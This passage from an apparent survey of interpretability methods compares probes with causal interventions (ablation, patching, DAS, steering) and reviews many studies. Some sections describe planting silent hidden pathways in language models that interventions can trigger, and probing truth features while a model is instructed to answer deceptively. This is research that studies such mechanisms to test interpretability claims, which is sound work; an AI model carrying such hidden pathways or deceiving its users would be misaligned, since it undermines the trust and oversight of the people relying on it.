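In the two-unit network, the second unit is both necessary for the output and sufficient to change it, but a unit can have one of these properties without the other. Suppose a network outputs "yes" if at least one of two units is positive. Making one unit positive is then sufficient for a "yes", but neither unit is necessary when both are positive. If the network instead outputs "yes" only when both units are positive, each is necessary for a "yes" and neither is sufficient.

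Barez and colleagues point out that ablation tests whether a unit is necessary, while patching tests whether it is sufficient. A null result in one test therefore doesn't predict the result of the other. Both results also depend on the inputs, because a unit can be necessary for hard reviews but redundant for easy ones.

To support a claim about a concept, an intervention also needs to be specific, meaning that it changes behaviour that depends on the concept and little else. For example, a steering vector might make a model label more reviews "positive" only because it makes the word "positive" more likely. The model would then also give that answer to unrelated questions. Researchers could detect this problem by asking the model to use different label words or to summarise the review.

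The most common control is a random direction. For steering and swapping, the random change should be the same length as the real one. For ablation, a completely random direction is too easy a comparison, because removing it barely changes anything. In 2,880 dimensions, it carries on average about 0.03% of the activations' variance, while a concept's direction may carry far more. *What Would Falsify It?* (2026) instead draws random directions from a normal distribution with the same covariance as the activations, which favours directions in which the activations vary more. It also reports necessity and the effect of swaps separately.

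Comparing an intervention with random directions cannot rule out every kind of general damage. A model that can no longer process text will classify reviews at chance, just like a model that has lost only sentiment. Researchers therefore also need to check that the output is still coherent and test unrelated behaviours, as *SteeringControl* (2025) does for steering methods. *A Sober Look at Steering Vectors for LLMs*, a 2024 post on the Alignment Forum, reports that steering often considerably degrades a model's performance, and that many studies don't measure this or underestimate it. It recommends running small versions of standard benchmarks and measuring perplexity (how badly the model predicts ordinary text) with and without steering. A vector may also fail on new inputs. *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors* (2024) concludes that steering vectors need more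 work before they produce the desired behaviour reliably.

### Damage and incomplete removal

A concept-removal experiment can mislead in two ways. Performance may fall even though the model doesn't use the concept, because the edit also damaged other information. It may also stay the same when the model does depend on the concept, because the edit left some of the concept behind.

In *How Reliable are Causal Probing Interventions?*, Canby, Davies and colleagues (2024) measured both problems in BERT. The model had to choose a singular or plural verb for sentences such as "the boy with the keys … the door". The interventions targeted the grammatical number of the subject ("boy") and should have left that of the nearer noun ("keys") unchanged. The researchers then used separate probes, trained on other sentences, to predict the number of each noun from the edited activations.

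Completeness is 1 if the probe's output for the subject matches the goal exactly. A counterfactual edit replaces singular with plural or the reverse, so the goal is for the probe to be certain of the opposite number. For erasure, the goal is a 50–50 split. Preservation is 1 if the output for the nearer noun does not change. Canby and colleagues call preservation "selectivity", but it is unrelated to Hewitt and Liang's measure of the same name. Reliability is the harmonic mean of completeness and preservation, which is low if either is low. The table shows four of the six methods at their most reliable settings in the final layer.

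| Method | Type of edit | Completeness | Preservation | Reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlterRep | Linear, counterfactual | 1.00 | 0.72 | 0.83 |
| FGSM | Nonlinear, counterfactual | 0.89 | 0.40 | 0.55 |
| INLP | Linear, erasure | 0.33 | 0.78 | 0.46 |
| RLACE | Linear, erasure | 0.30 | 0.78 | 0.43 |

AlterRep uses the same probes as INLP, but moves the activation across their decision boundaries instead of removing their directions. FGSM moves the activation along the gradient of a nonlinear probe towards the opposite label. RLACE searches for the smallest subspace whose removal prevents linear probes from predicting the label.

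No method was reliable at every layer. Nonlinear edits were the most reliable in layers 1 to 9 and AlterRep in layers 10 to 12, while the two erasure methods were the least reliable almost everywhere. More reliable edits generally had larger effects on BERT's answers. Without intervention, BERT chose the right verb form 98.62% of the time, and in most settings AlterRep reversed nearly all of its choices.

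However, erasure can get a low completeness score even when it works, because the score requires the probe to be split 50–50 on every sentence. Suppose the probe is 95% sure of "singular" for half of the erased activations and 95% sure of "plural" for the other half, with no relation to the true number. The probe's predictions then carry no information about the true number, but completeness is only 0.1. Canby and colleagues acknowledge that their probes never saw erased activations during training, and that no English sentence has a subject without a number. They regard this as a problem with erasure itself, and it is a good reason to prefer counterfactual edits, which are at least meant to produce activations that a real sentence could produce. But the low scores for INLP and RLACE don't establish that the subject's number was still available to BERT after erasure.

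### Backup pathways

Ablation can also have no effect because another part of the network takes over. Suppose the two-unit network outputs the value of its second unit, or of its first if the second is zero. Setting the second unit to zero then does not change the output, even though the output depends entirely on that unit in every normal run.

Language models have backups of this kind. Makelov and colleagues cite a finding by McGrath and colleagues that ablating one component can cause later, normally inactive components to start working. Earlier research on GPT-2 small also found backup heads for copying names.

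A null result is therefore more convincing if researchers remove the likely backups along with the main component. They can also hold later components at their original values and measure the main component's direct effect on the output. Removing a direction at every layer and token, as Radwan did for sentiment, prevents later layers from restoring information along that direction, but they can still restore it along others.

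### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can create an activation that no input would produce. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) gives a simple example. Suppose the activations of a class fill a disc of radius $r$. Combining the first coordinate of the point at the right edge with the second coordinate of the point at the top gives a new point $\sqrt2\,r$ from the centre, outside the disc. Enough swaps of this kind will produce points outside any shape except a box aligned with the coordinate axes.

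Grant and colleagues found such departures for three common methods in real models, including DAS. The departures are harmless if they have no effect on later layers, like changes to the first unit of the two-unit network. They become a problem if they trigger a computation that the model never uses on real inputs, because the intervention can then produce the expected answer through that computation.

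To find out how often this happens, Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, planted hidden pathways in four language models with 124 million to 7 billion parameters. A typical planted neuron computes

$$a=\mathrm{ReLU}(u\cdot x-b)$$

where $x$ is the input to an MLP and $u$ is a chosen direction. The threshold $b$ is slightly higher than $u\cdot x$ ever gets on the test prompts. The neuron is therefore silent on all of them and the model behaves as before, but an intervention that pushes the activation past the threshold turns it on. Because Liu and Chen could switch the pathways off, they knew which interventions depended on them.

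Liu and Chen trained DAS on models with planted pathways that drove individual neurons outside their normal range. DAS found these pathways easily, and 81% to 100% of its successes came mostly through them. The distance between the edited activation and its nearest natural neighbours did not help identify these successes. On a task that involved continuing "The king from Paris said that" with "he" or "she", this distance had a ranking score of only 0.21 to 0.46, where guessing gets 0.5.

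A better check examines what happens after the intervention. Liu and Chen reran the model while keeping every later MLP neuron within its range in normal runs that end in the same answer. If the effect disappears, it depended on abnormal activity. This check scored 0.82 to 1.00 when individual neurons left their normal range, but 0.39 to 0.70 in the three larger models when every neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was abnormal.

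Abnormal activity was rare in unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, where at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on it. In Qwen2.5-7B, one version of DAS had to avoid the direction that normally carries the information, and about 30% of its successes on subject–verb agreement depended on abnormal activity. A search restricted in this way can therefore find an abnormal route even in an unmodified model. The true shares could be higher, because the check can miss abnormal combinations of normal values.

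### The subspace patching illusion

Makelov and colleagues had already shown how a single-direction swap can mislead even when the model doesn't use the direction. Their example is a network with three hidden units. For an input $x$, the activation is $(x, 0, x)$ and the output is

$$2h_2+h_3=x$$

The first unit varies with the input but doesn't affect the output. The second would affect the output if it varied, but it is always 0. Only the third passes the input on to the output.

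Now suppose we swap along the direction $v=(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$, which leaves out the third unit. With a base input of 1 and a source input of 5, the base activation is (1, 0, 1) and the source activation is (5, 0, 5), so the swap adds (2, 2, 0). The patched activation is (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2\cdot2+1=5$, the same as if we had swapped the third unit. The difference between the inputs comes from the first unit, and swapping along $v$ carries it into the second unit, which is normally silent. Swapping the first two units completely would have no effect, since the second is 0 in both runs.

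Makelov and colleagues found the same pattern in GPT-2 small. The model had to complete sentences that mention two people, say Mary and John, and then break off after "John gave a bottle of milk to". It gives "Mary" a higher probability than "John", and earlier work had traced this to a signal about which name comes first. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to look for that signal in the hidden neurons of an MLP and in the residual stream after the same layer. The MLP's 3,072 hidden neurons write to a residual stream with 768 dimensions, so at least 2,304 dimensions of their activation space have no effect on anything later.

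The table shows how much each swap closed the gap between the model's scores for the two names, and how often the model changed its answer to the wrong name. A gap closure of 100% means that the swap closed the whole gap on average.

| Swap | Gap closed | Answers flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction in the MLP | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Only the part of it that can affect later layers | 13.5% | 0.2% |
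| Whole MLP activation | −8% | 0.0% |
| Learned direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Only the part of it that the name-copying heads can read | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Whole residual stream activation | 123.6% | 54.8% |

Removing the part of the MLP direction that cannot reach the output eliminates most of the direction's effect, and swapping the whole MLP activation doesn't help. The residual stream direction passes both tests. It also has a cosine of 0.78 with the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive, compared with about 0.03 for random directions. Makelov and colleagues also found an effective direction in the MLP after replacing its weights with random ones, so the effect does not depend on anything the MLP has learned.

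Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and argue that such directions reflect how networks spread information over many units. They also argue that the test would label as illusions directions that everyone accepts. In the three-unit network, the part of the third unit's direction that can affect the output is (0, 0.4, 0.2). When they swap along this part alone, the output is 1.8 instead of 5, so the third unit would count as an illusion too.

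The formula for a swap requires rescaling the remaining part to length 1, which this calculation omits. With rescaling, the output is 5, so the third unit passes. But the misleading direction also passes, because a network with a single output depends on only one direction in the hidden layer, and both parts point along it. Wu and colleagues are therefore right that the test cannot separate the two directions in this small network, but the reason is not the one implied by their calculation. Makelov and colleagues themselves note that rotating the hidden layer would exchange the two directions.

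Wu and colleagues' other main objection is that the MLP direction in GPT-2 flipped only about 4% of the answers, which they consider a failure to find anything. They also point out that partly closing the gap can mean very little. If the model's probability for the right name drops from 0.505 to 0.5025, the gap closes by about half but the answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues reply that several components often contribute to the same behavior, so three components that each close half of the gap would together change the answer.

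Both groups got nearly the same results. When Wu and colleagues ran DAS, it reached about 70% interchange accuracy in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP. Whatever the phenomenon should be called, finding an effective direction in the MLP is not evidence that the MLP normally carries the signal. A researcher who finds such a direction inside a component should therefore also swap the whole component. The residual stream is a safer place to look, because the output of all earlier layers at a token position passes through it.

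### Alignment maps that fit any network

DAS can only rotate the activation space, which limits what it can find. In *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) replaced the rotation with an alignment map that can be any reversible function. They proved that, under fairly mild assumptions, such a map can match any algorithm to any network that solves the task. The main assumptions are that no two inputs have the same activation at a layer and that every answer is reachable from every layer.

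If an activation identifies its input, a flexible enough map can recover both inputs, run the algorithm on them, and select an activation that leads to the required answer. The map then performs the computation that researchers attribute to the network. A powerful probe creates the same problem when it learns the task itself.

In practice, interchange accuracy can be high even when the network cannot solve the task. Sutter and colleagues used a nonlinear map with Pythia models on the same kind of name task and reached 100% interchange accuracy in models with random weights. Pythia-410M started to learn the task only around training step 3,000, but the most complex map was nearly perfect at every stage of training. The accuracy of a linear map, by contrast, rose roughly along with the model's own performance.

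Testing on new examples is a partial defence. The nonlinear map failed when the test sentences contained names not in its training data, so it had not found a general rule for that task. Restricting the map to rotations also helps, but linear maps sometimes scored higher than the model, which suggests they too can learn some of the task. The restriction also assumes that the network represents the concept linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this a dilemma, because a linear map may miss a nonlinear representation, while a sufficiently flexible map can appear to find the concept anywhere.

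### The linear representation hypothesis

Most of the methods in this section rely on the linear representation hypothesis, the view that networks represent concepts as directions in activation space. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes a strong form, which covers all concepts that a network uses, from a weak form, which covers only some. The strong form has known counterexamples. GPT-2 small and Mistral 7B, for instance, represent the days of the week as points on a circle. The weak form is almost impossible to refute, because its defenders can always say that a counterexample is a concept the hypothesis doesn't cover.

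Lee and colleagues also describe three more precise versions, which Park and colleagues proposed:

- In the subspace version, matched pairs such as "king" and "queen" or "man" and "woman" all differ along a shared direction.
- In the readout version, a linear probe can measure the concept.
- In the intervention version, adding a vector changes the concept.

Park and colleagues unified the three versions mathematically, but only for a model's final layer. Elsewhere, one version can be true while another is false. In the two-unit network, for example, the readout version is true of the first unit but the intervention version is false. Lee and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers specify the model, layer, concept and data for any claim, and whether it is about how the network forms a representation or how it uses one.

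*How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) reports that, as of August 2025, nobody had found a pretrained language model that uses a nonlinear representation of a causal variable. The circle of weekdays counts as linear here because it lies in a plane, which is a linear subspace. This finding supports the hypothesis somewhat, but less than it might seem, because most searches have used linear methods.

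In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (November 2026), John Hewitt, who had introduced control tasks with Liang, directly challenged the intervention version of that hypothesis. The paper tested two common assumptions: that moving further along a direction makes a concept stronger, and that adding two directions combines their concepts. Hewitt learned a single vector that steered a language model towards only one task at each of four strengths, and a different task each time. One of the tasks was to write with negative sentiment. Hewitt also found two vectors that steered towards different tasks, but whose sum steered towards an unrelated third one.

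Such behaviour is possible because the layers after the intervention are nonlinear. If $s$ is the value along the steering direction, three ReLU neurons can compute

$$\mathrm{ReLU}(s-1)-2\,\mathrm{ReLU}(s-2)+\mathrm{ReLU}(s-3)$$

This is 0 up to $s=1$, rises to 1 at $s=2$, and is 0 again from $s=3$ on. A network with several such bumps at different values of $s$ could behave differently at each strength. This is only an illustration, not Hewitt's account of what happens in the model.

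One objection to Hewitt's vectors is that they are artificial, because an optimizer searched for them. Hewitt replies that differences between centroids are no more natural, and that learned vectors steer better and with fewer side effects. This is a good answer for controlling a model, but for finding out how a model represents sentiment, it also matters whether real inputs ever move the activations as far along the vector as steering does. Liu and Chen's planted pathways show that a search for the right output can succeed through routes that real inputs never use, and the same may be true at some of Hewitt's four steering strengths.

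Hewitt accepts that networks have a surprising amount of linear structure and that some directions may work linearly. The experiments also don't count against the readout version, since linear probes can work well even if later layers respond to a direction in complicated ways. But they do give reason to doubt that a vector is a concept's direction just because steering with it works. A researcher who had tested Hewitt's vector only at the strength that produces negative sentiment would have called it a sentiment direction, and only tests at other strengths and on other tasks would have revealed the mistake.

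## Studies that measure decodability and causal use together

In the two-unit network, a probe on the first unit always predicts the label, yet changing that unit never changes the output. Researchers have looked for the same mismatch in trained networks by running probes and interventions on the same model and concept. Some found activations that are easy to decode but don't affect the output, or activations that affect the output but are hard to decode. Others found that decodability predicts fairly well where an intervention will work.

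### An image model that counts shapes

In *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, Huang and Chang (2025) studied a 12-layer vision transformer. They fine-tuned it on artificial images until it counted one to ten black shapes without error. The network has tokens for the image patches and a summary token, called CLS, whose final activation determines the answer.

They used pairs of images that differ by one or more shapes. At each layer, they copied the activation of a shape or of the CLS token from one image's run into the other's and checked whether the answer changed. They also trained linear probes to predict the count from a single token.

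| Activation | Probe accuracy for the count | Effect of patching on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object token, middle layers | Low but rising | Changes it |
| Object token, final layers | Above 90% | None |
| CLS token, middle layers | Above 90% | None |

Patching the CLS token changed the answer only in the final layers.

The middle-layer patch replaced a square's activation with that of the same square in an image that also contained a rectangle. The two images were identical at that location, but the patch changed the network's output from 1 to 2. The square's activation must therefore have contained information about the rest of the image, although a probe could barely decode the count from it.

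However, the probing task was harder than the patching task. The probe had to distinguish ten counts after training on 768-dimensional activations from about 750 images, while the patch only had to change the answer from 1 to 2. An activation that encoded only the presence of another shape would pass the patching test but fail the probing test. This would also explain why the answer rose from 1 to 2 but never to 3 when Huang and Chang copied a rectangle's activation from an image with three shapes into an image with only the rectangle.

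The result for object tokens in the final layers is partly due to the design of the network. Object tokens can affect the answer only if attention carries their information to the CLS token. After the last attention step, they cannot affect the answer, whatever the network has learned, even though a probe can still read the count from them.

The CLS token in the middle layers is the most ambiguous case. Later layers keep adding information to its residual stream from object tokens that still reflect the original image. If the layers up to the patch supply a quarter of the final signal, the patch moves that signal only a quarter of the way from 1 to 2, and the network still answers 1. Huang and Chang suggest a similar explanation, which they call preliminary. Researchers could test it by patching the CLS token and blocking it from attending to the object tokens in later layers. If the answer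 then followed the patched count, that would show the network can use the middle-layer information.

The evidence comes from one network, one artificial task and 20 sets of images, but it is enough to show that probe accuracy can peak at a layer where patching has no effect.

### Probes that point in quiet directions

A probe can also fail because its fitting procedure picks the wrong direction, even when the network uses the concept. *Pretty Linear Liars* (Emneby, Yocum and Allen, 2026) explains how this happens for probes that predict a number, such as a birth year. The simplest of these, ordinary least squares, minimizes the squared prediction error. Ridge regression adds a penalty $\lambda\|w\|^2$ on the weights.

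To see which direction each method picks, subtract the averages from the activations and the target, then describe each activation by its coordinates along the principal components. These coordinates are uncorrelated across the data, so the fit splits into a separate problem for each component. If input $j$ has coordinate $z_j$ and target value $f_j$, the weight $w$ on that component minimizes

$$\sum_{j=1}^{n}(wz_j-f_j)^2+\lambda w^2$$

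Setting the derivative to zero gives

$$w=\frac{\sum_j z_jf_j}{\sum_j z_j^2+\lambda}=\frac{\mathrm{cov}}{\sigma^2+\lambda/n}$$

where $\mathrm{cov}$ is the covariance between the coordinate and the target in the sample, and $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the coordinate.

Now take a direction that has nothing to do with the target. In a finite sample, its covariance with the target is not exactly zero but typically about $\sigma\sigma_f/\sqrt n$, where $\sigma_f$ is the standard deviation of the target. Without a penalty, its weight is therefore about

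$$|w|\approx\frac{\sigma_f}{\sigma\sqrt n}$$

which grows without limit as $\sigma$ shrinks. The less the activations vary along an irrelevant direction, the more weight the probe puts on it. With a penalty, the denominator cannot fall below $\lambda/n$, so the weight shrinks towards zero instead.

For example, suppose there are 8,000 inputs, the target has a standard deviation of 1, and the activations have only two directions. The useful direction has a standard deviation of 2 and a correlation of 0.5 with the target, so its covariance with the target is 1 and its weight is $1/4$. The other direction is irrelevant, but its standard deviation is only 0.001, so a small chance correlation with the target gives it a weight of about 11. This direction changes the probe's predictions by only about 0.01, which hardly affects accuracy, but the probe points almost exactly along it. Swapping the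 value along the probe's direction between two inputs would typically move the activation along the useful direction by less than a thousandth of its normal spread. With $\lambda=10{,}000$, the weights become 0.19 and 0.000009, and the probe points along the useful direction.

Emneby and colleagues tested this on two networks. The first was a small transformer trained to predict symbols from a random process with three hidden states. The right prediction depends only on the probabilities of the three states, so they could calculate exactly what the network should output after any intervention. The second was Llama-2-7B, which had to complete "[name] was born in 19" for 8,000 people. They replaced one person's value along the probe's direction with another's and compared the predicted decade with the second person's.

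They chose the ridge penalty that gave the best interventions. As a reference, they used DAS, which learns directions from the results of interventions. Both losses in the table are mean squared errors, so lower is better.

| Network | Method | Probe loss | Intervention loss | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small transformer | Least squares | 0.00009 | 0.214 | 0.00000001 | 89.8° |
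| Small transformer | Ridge | 0.0040 | 0.0020 | 5.1 | 28.9° |
| Small transformer | DAS | 0.0032 | 0.0019 | 9.7 | 0° |
| Llama-2-7B | Least squares | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.02 | 84.7° |
| Llama-2-7B | Ridge | 0.25 | 7.1 | 3.8 | 26.3° |
| Llama-2-7B | DAS | 0.69 | 6.4 | 8.3 | 0° |

In both networks, the least-squares probe had the lowest probe loss and the highest intervention loss. In Llama-2-7B, its intervention loss was the same as with no intervention. Ridge regression and DAS roughly halved that loss, but their predictions were still off by about two and a half decades.

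Testing on new inputs would have exposed the problem in Llama-2-7B. When Emneby and colleagues held back a fifth of the people, the least-squares probe's loss was 0.05 on its training data and 0.38 on the held-out people, while ridge regression's losses were 0.27 and 0.28. Under standard regression theory, overfitting with 6,400 training examples in 4,096 dimensions should make the test loss about 7.7 times the training loss, which is close to the least-squares probe's measured ratio of 7.6.

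The same check failed on the small transformer. The least-squares probe was more accurate than the ridge probe even on new sequences, with a loss of 0.0004 against 0.0049, yet had practically no effect on the output. About 92% of its squared weight lay on a single direction along which the activations vary by about a billionth. Directions with so little variation can apparently carry a faint but reproducible trace of the target that the network does not use.

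The derivation shows that unpenalized probes don't reliably identify what a network uses, but it doesn't prove that penalized ones find the right direction. A penalty can also be too large. In Llama-2-7B, the ridge direction turned towards the DAS direction as the penalty grew, then away from it again. The best ridge direction largely ignored the largest principal component, even though that component had about 6,700 times as much variance as the ridge direction, so a large penalty doesn't simply favour the directions with the most variance.

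### The parts of a truth probe

The derivation covers probes that predict numbers, but most probes are logistic. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) found a similar instability in logistic probes that use the activations of Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to predict whether a statement is true. Training accuracy was 98% to 100% at every penalty strength they tried, but the strongly penalized and unpenalized probes shared only about 4 of the 30 features each relied on most.

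The features came from a sparse autoencoder, a network trained to rewrite each activation as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large learned collection. Each direction, or feature, has its own strength in each activation. If feature $i$ has direction $d_i$ and strength $f_i$, a probe with weights $w$ gives the score

$$w\cdot h\approx\sum_i f_i\,(w\cdot d_i)$$

A feature can therefore point almost exactly along the probe and contribute nothing, because its strength is zero on the inputs in question.

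For their main experiment, Tiwari and colleagues used a probe for truth that doesn't require choosing a penalty. It separated true from false statements with a ranking score of 0.98. They told the model to answer deceptively, asked it whether statements were true or false, and removed different sets of features just before it answered. Features that pointed along the probe counted as shared if they were also among those with the strongest estimated effect on the model's preference for "True" over "False", and as probe-only if they were not.

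Removing 16 shared features changed 13% of the answers, and removing 54 changed 27%. Removing probe-only features changed 6%, and removing random features changed 1%. A stricter test used half of the statements to choose the features and the other half to measure the effect of removing them. Removing the shared features then changed 12.2% of the answers, and removing the probe-only features changed 8.5%, so part of the original gap may have come from choosing and testing features on the same statements.

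Removing the probe's whole direction changed 18.1% of the answers, so the model does use that direction. Tiwari and colleagues got nearly the same effect, 17.6%, with only 16 features when they considered how active each feature was as well as its direction. The 16 features most aligned with the probe changed only 6.1% of the answers. The probe therefore helped to identify what the model relies on, but its weights alone were not enough.

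It is less clear that the shared features represent truth. In one test with 800 statements, removing these features changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True". This fits Tiwari and colleagues' argument that the features supply evidence for "True", but it would also happen if removing them pushed the model towards the word "False" regardless of the statement. The experiments cover one model, one layer and one task.

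### A readable answer that is not yet a decision

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and researchers use probes to find when the answer can first be decoded from the activations. Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) point out in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* that a probe for the final answer may detect the model's preparation to name a candidate answer rather than a decision. Just before the model writes that name, its activation must contain whatever is needed to write it.

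To separate the two, they looked at moments when the model was about to name a wrong candidate and had not yet named the right one. They trained one probe to predict the next candidate the model would name and another to predict its final answer, both from the same activations. They used artificial puzzles with several candidates and analysed only the puzzles the model solved.

| Model | Next candidate named | Chance | Final answer | Chance |
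|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 96.6% | 23.4% | 22.1% | 18.6% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 86.7% | 24.4% | 24.0% | 19.2% |

The probes could decode the next name very well, but they could hardly decode the final answer until just before the model wrote it. In Qwen3.5-4B, accuracy for the final answer was 18.2% sixteen tokens before it first appeared in the conclusion and 85.7% one token before.

A low score could also mean that the probe was too weak. To test this, Han and colleagues added an artificial signal for the right answer to the activations. At a tenth of full strength, the signal raised the probe's accuracy for Qwen3.5-4B's final answer to 31.7%, so the probe would have detected a signal of that size and form. The model could still represent its answer more faintly or in a different form.

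Another setting gave the opposite result. When Qwen3-8B reasoned about multiple-choice exam questions, a probe that used all earlier tokens beat the best constant guess by 62.8 percentage points when predicting the model's final answer, but by only 23.0 points when predicting the next option the model would mention. It could predict the final answer well even before the model had mentioned any option. On questions the model got wrong, the probe predicted the model's answer 79.8% of the time and the correct answer only 11.5% of the time, so it was not simply solving the questions itself.

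Even this strong result does not show when the model commits to an answer. Showing that would require an intervention. In the puzzle task, Han and colleagues tried to steer Qwen3.5-4B along the direction that their probe was most sensitive to. They first tested the method at the point where the model writes its final answer, where steering should have been easiest. It changed none of 400 answers, so they drew no conclusion from the experiment. Without this check, they might have taken the lack of an effect as evidence that the model doesn't use the information.

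They then tried a cruder intervention, replacing the whole activation before one candidate's name with the activation from before another's. The model named the other candidate in 70.0% of cases, compared with 8.6% when the replacement came from a random position. Its final answer changed in only 0.5% of cases, compared with 0.3% without an intervention. These results fit the view that preparing to write a name is different from choosing an answer. But the experiment was exploratory, and it is not very surprising that an activation from just before a name makes the model write that name.

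### Perfect probes at all 32 layers

A probe can also succeed so easily that its accuracy is uninformative. In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) asked whether training on images changes how a model solves spatial problems in text. They compared a task of evaluating logical expressions with a navigation task, in which the model determines whether walking instructions lead back to the start.

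In Chameleon-7B, which processes text and images as one sequence of tokens, linear probes distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to vocabulary, since one task contains words such as "left" and "forward" and the other contains "True" and "and". Because the accuracy is the same at every layer, it cannot show which layers the model uses to perform either task.

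The interventions gave a much more specific result. Zhang and colleagues removed the direction between the average text embedding and the average image embedding, one layer at a time. Removing it at layer 5 lowered accuracy on navigation by 27.6 percentage points and raised accuracy on logic by 5.6. At layer 20, removing it had almost no effect on navigation.

This shows where intervening affects the model's performance, but perhaps not where the model does spatial reasoning. Both tasks have two possible answers, so guessing would score about 50%, but Chameleon-7B scored only about 42% on navigation and 39% on logic before the intervention. Its navigation score may have dropped to about 14% partly because it more often failed to give a usable yes or no.

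The direction whose removal has the largest effect can be one of the hardest to decode from. In Qwen3-VL-8B, a probe that used only the direction between text and image activations separated the tasks with 54.0% accuracy at layer 8, while probes on random directions averaged 82.5%. Yet removing this direction damaged a spatial task far more than removing any of 100 random directions did. By contrast, in part of BAGEL, a model that can also generate images, a similar direction separated the tasks with up to about 73% accuracy, but removing it did not selectively harm spatial tasks.

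To rule out differences in vocabulary between tasks, Zhang and colleagues also trained probes on navigation problems alone. In ten models, the probes predicted whether a walk ended ahead of or behind its starting point with 83% to 90% accuracy, compared with 67% for always choosing the more common answer. Probe accuracy was 90% for Emu3, although the model itself answered only 12% to 18% of these problems correctly. They conclude that Emu3 encodes the information but does not use it.

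That may be too generous. In Emu3 and most of the other models, the end position was easiest to decode at the earliest recorded layer, so a probe might be estimating it from how often words such as "forward" occur. Emu3's score is also far below the roughly 50% expected from guessing, so many of its errors may be due to answer format.

### Truth directions that affect answers

Other studies found much better agreement between probes and interventions. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2024), an influential early example, Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark found that language models represent the truth of simple factual statements approximately linearly. They also intervened on the activations to test whether this representation affected the models' behaviour.

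Tiwari and colleagues describe later work that complicated the picture. Bürger and colleagues found that a truth probe must account for whether a statement is affirmative or negated. Long and colleagues then found that truth-related representations change when a model is instructed to deceive. The direction that Tiwari and colleagues tested comes from this line of research. The effect of removing it is clear evidence of causal use, but more than four fifths of the answers stayed the same.

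### Readouts that predict where steering works

Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, looked for a way to predict whether steering will work before trying it. Billa used the logit lens, which applies a model's own output step to an activation from an earlier layer and doesn't require training a probe. Each layer's score is the share of prompts for which the logit lens gives the right next word. Billa then steered with the difference between two centroids and measured how much the probability of the target word rose.

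Across 24 concepts with two possible answers each, the highest readout accuracy at any layer predicted the largest steering effect, with rank correlations of 0.86 to 0.91 in five models. In Llama-3.1-8B, readout accuracy for continents reached about 70%, and steering could raise the probability of the target continent by 77 percentage points. For concepts with readout accuracy below 5%, such as whether a number is odd or even, steering usually changed the probability of the target answer by less than one percentage point.

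If the remaining layers change little, adding a vector $d$ to the activation changes a word's score by about $E_w\cdot d$, where $E_w$ is the word's output vector. Steering with the difference between the centroids can then work only if that difference points towards the target word's output vector, and a good readout indicates that the concept lies along such directions. This fits Yang and colleagues' finding that accuracy depends on alignment with the output vectors.

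Billa's logistic probe was over 93% accurate at every layer of Gemma-2-2B, but steering in the early layers had no effect, so the probe would have been a poor guide to where steering works. Its accuracy is also less impressive if it separated the same two groups of prompts as the steering vectors. Between 1% and 12% of the prompts in each group had the target answer, so a probe that always predicted "no" would have been right 88% to 99% of the time.

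Billa also trained a small nonlinear network to correct each activation before the output step. With this correction, the right word in sequences such as "Monday, Tuesday, Wednesday" was readable 91% of the time at layer 5, while the rate without the correction stayed at zero until layer 18. The early layers therefore contained information about the answer in a form that simple steering could not use.

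Some of the correlation comes from concepts with a readout near zero, which nearly all fail to steer. Without them, the correlation was still 0.84 to 0.93 in three models but only about 0.5 in Gemma-2-2B and Pythia-2.8B. For geography questions in Gemma-2-2B, readout was best at layer 25, where steering had only 0.1% of its effect at layer 22. Because Billa measured steering success by the probability of a single word, both measures also depend on the same output vectors, which makes agreement more likely.

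A readout may be unnecessary for behaviour that is not tied to one word. In a small test with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, steering the model towards refusing requests worked at the middle layer, where the activations for the two classes were already almost completely separable.

### Angles that begin to track predictions

In *Depth-Wise Emergence of Prediction-Centric Geometry in Large Language Models*, Haim and McNamee (2026) found that distances between activations become informative at about the depth where interventions on the last token begin to work. They gave three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters problems such as "Four months from May is". At each layer, they shifted either the starting month's activation towards another month's centroid or the last token's activation towards the centroid for another predicted answer.

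Shifting the starting month changed the answer mainly in the first two thirds of the layers, and shifting the last token changed it mainly in the last third. In ordinary Wikipedia text, the angles between early-layer activations of different words were unrelated to how similar the models' next-word predictions were. In the last third of the layers, smaller angles began to go with more similar predictions. Euclidean distances showed no stable relationship with prediction similarity.

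A further intervention supports the role of angles. In the last third, changing only the direction of the last token's activation was enough to change the answer, while changing only its length was not. This makes sense near the output, because

$$E_w\cdot h=\|h\|\left(E_w\cdot\frac{h}{\|h\|}\right)$$

Multiplying the final activation by a positive number multiplies every word's score by that number. This may raise or lower the probability of the highest-scoring word, but that word still scores highest.

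Here a measure of similarity and an intervention agree because both concern the model's prediction. In the early layers, angles may reflect the input instead. The change in geometry and the change in control appear at similar depths, but this doesn't show that the first causes the second. Haim and McNamee measured them on different texts and ran interventions on only one kind of task.

### Separate circuits for encoding and generation

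A model can recognize something without mentioning it. For example, when a report quotes an insult, the model might continue it by writing that the platform removed the post. In *How Do Linear Probes Emerge?*, Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) traced which internal features raise a probe's score for a concept and which raise the score of the next token. They then removed the features that appear in only one of these two circuits, or in both. The table shows the results for Gemma-2-2B.

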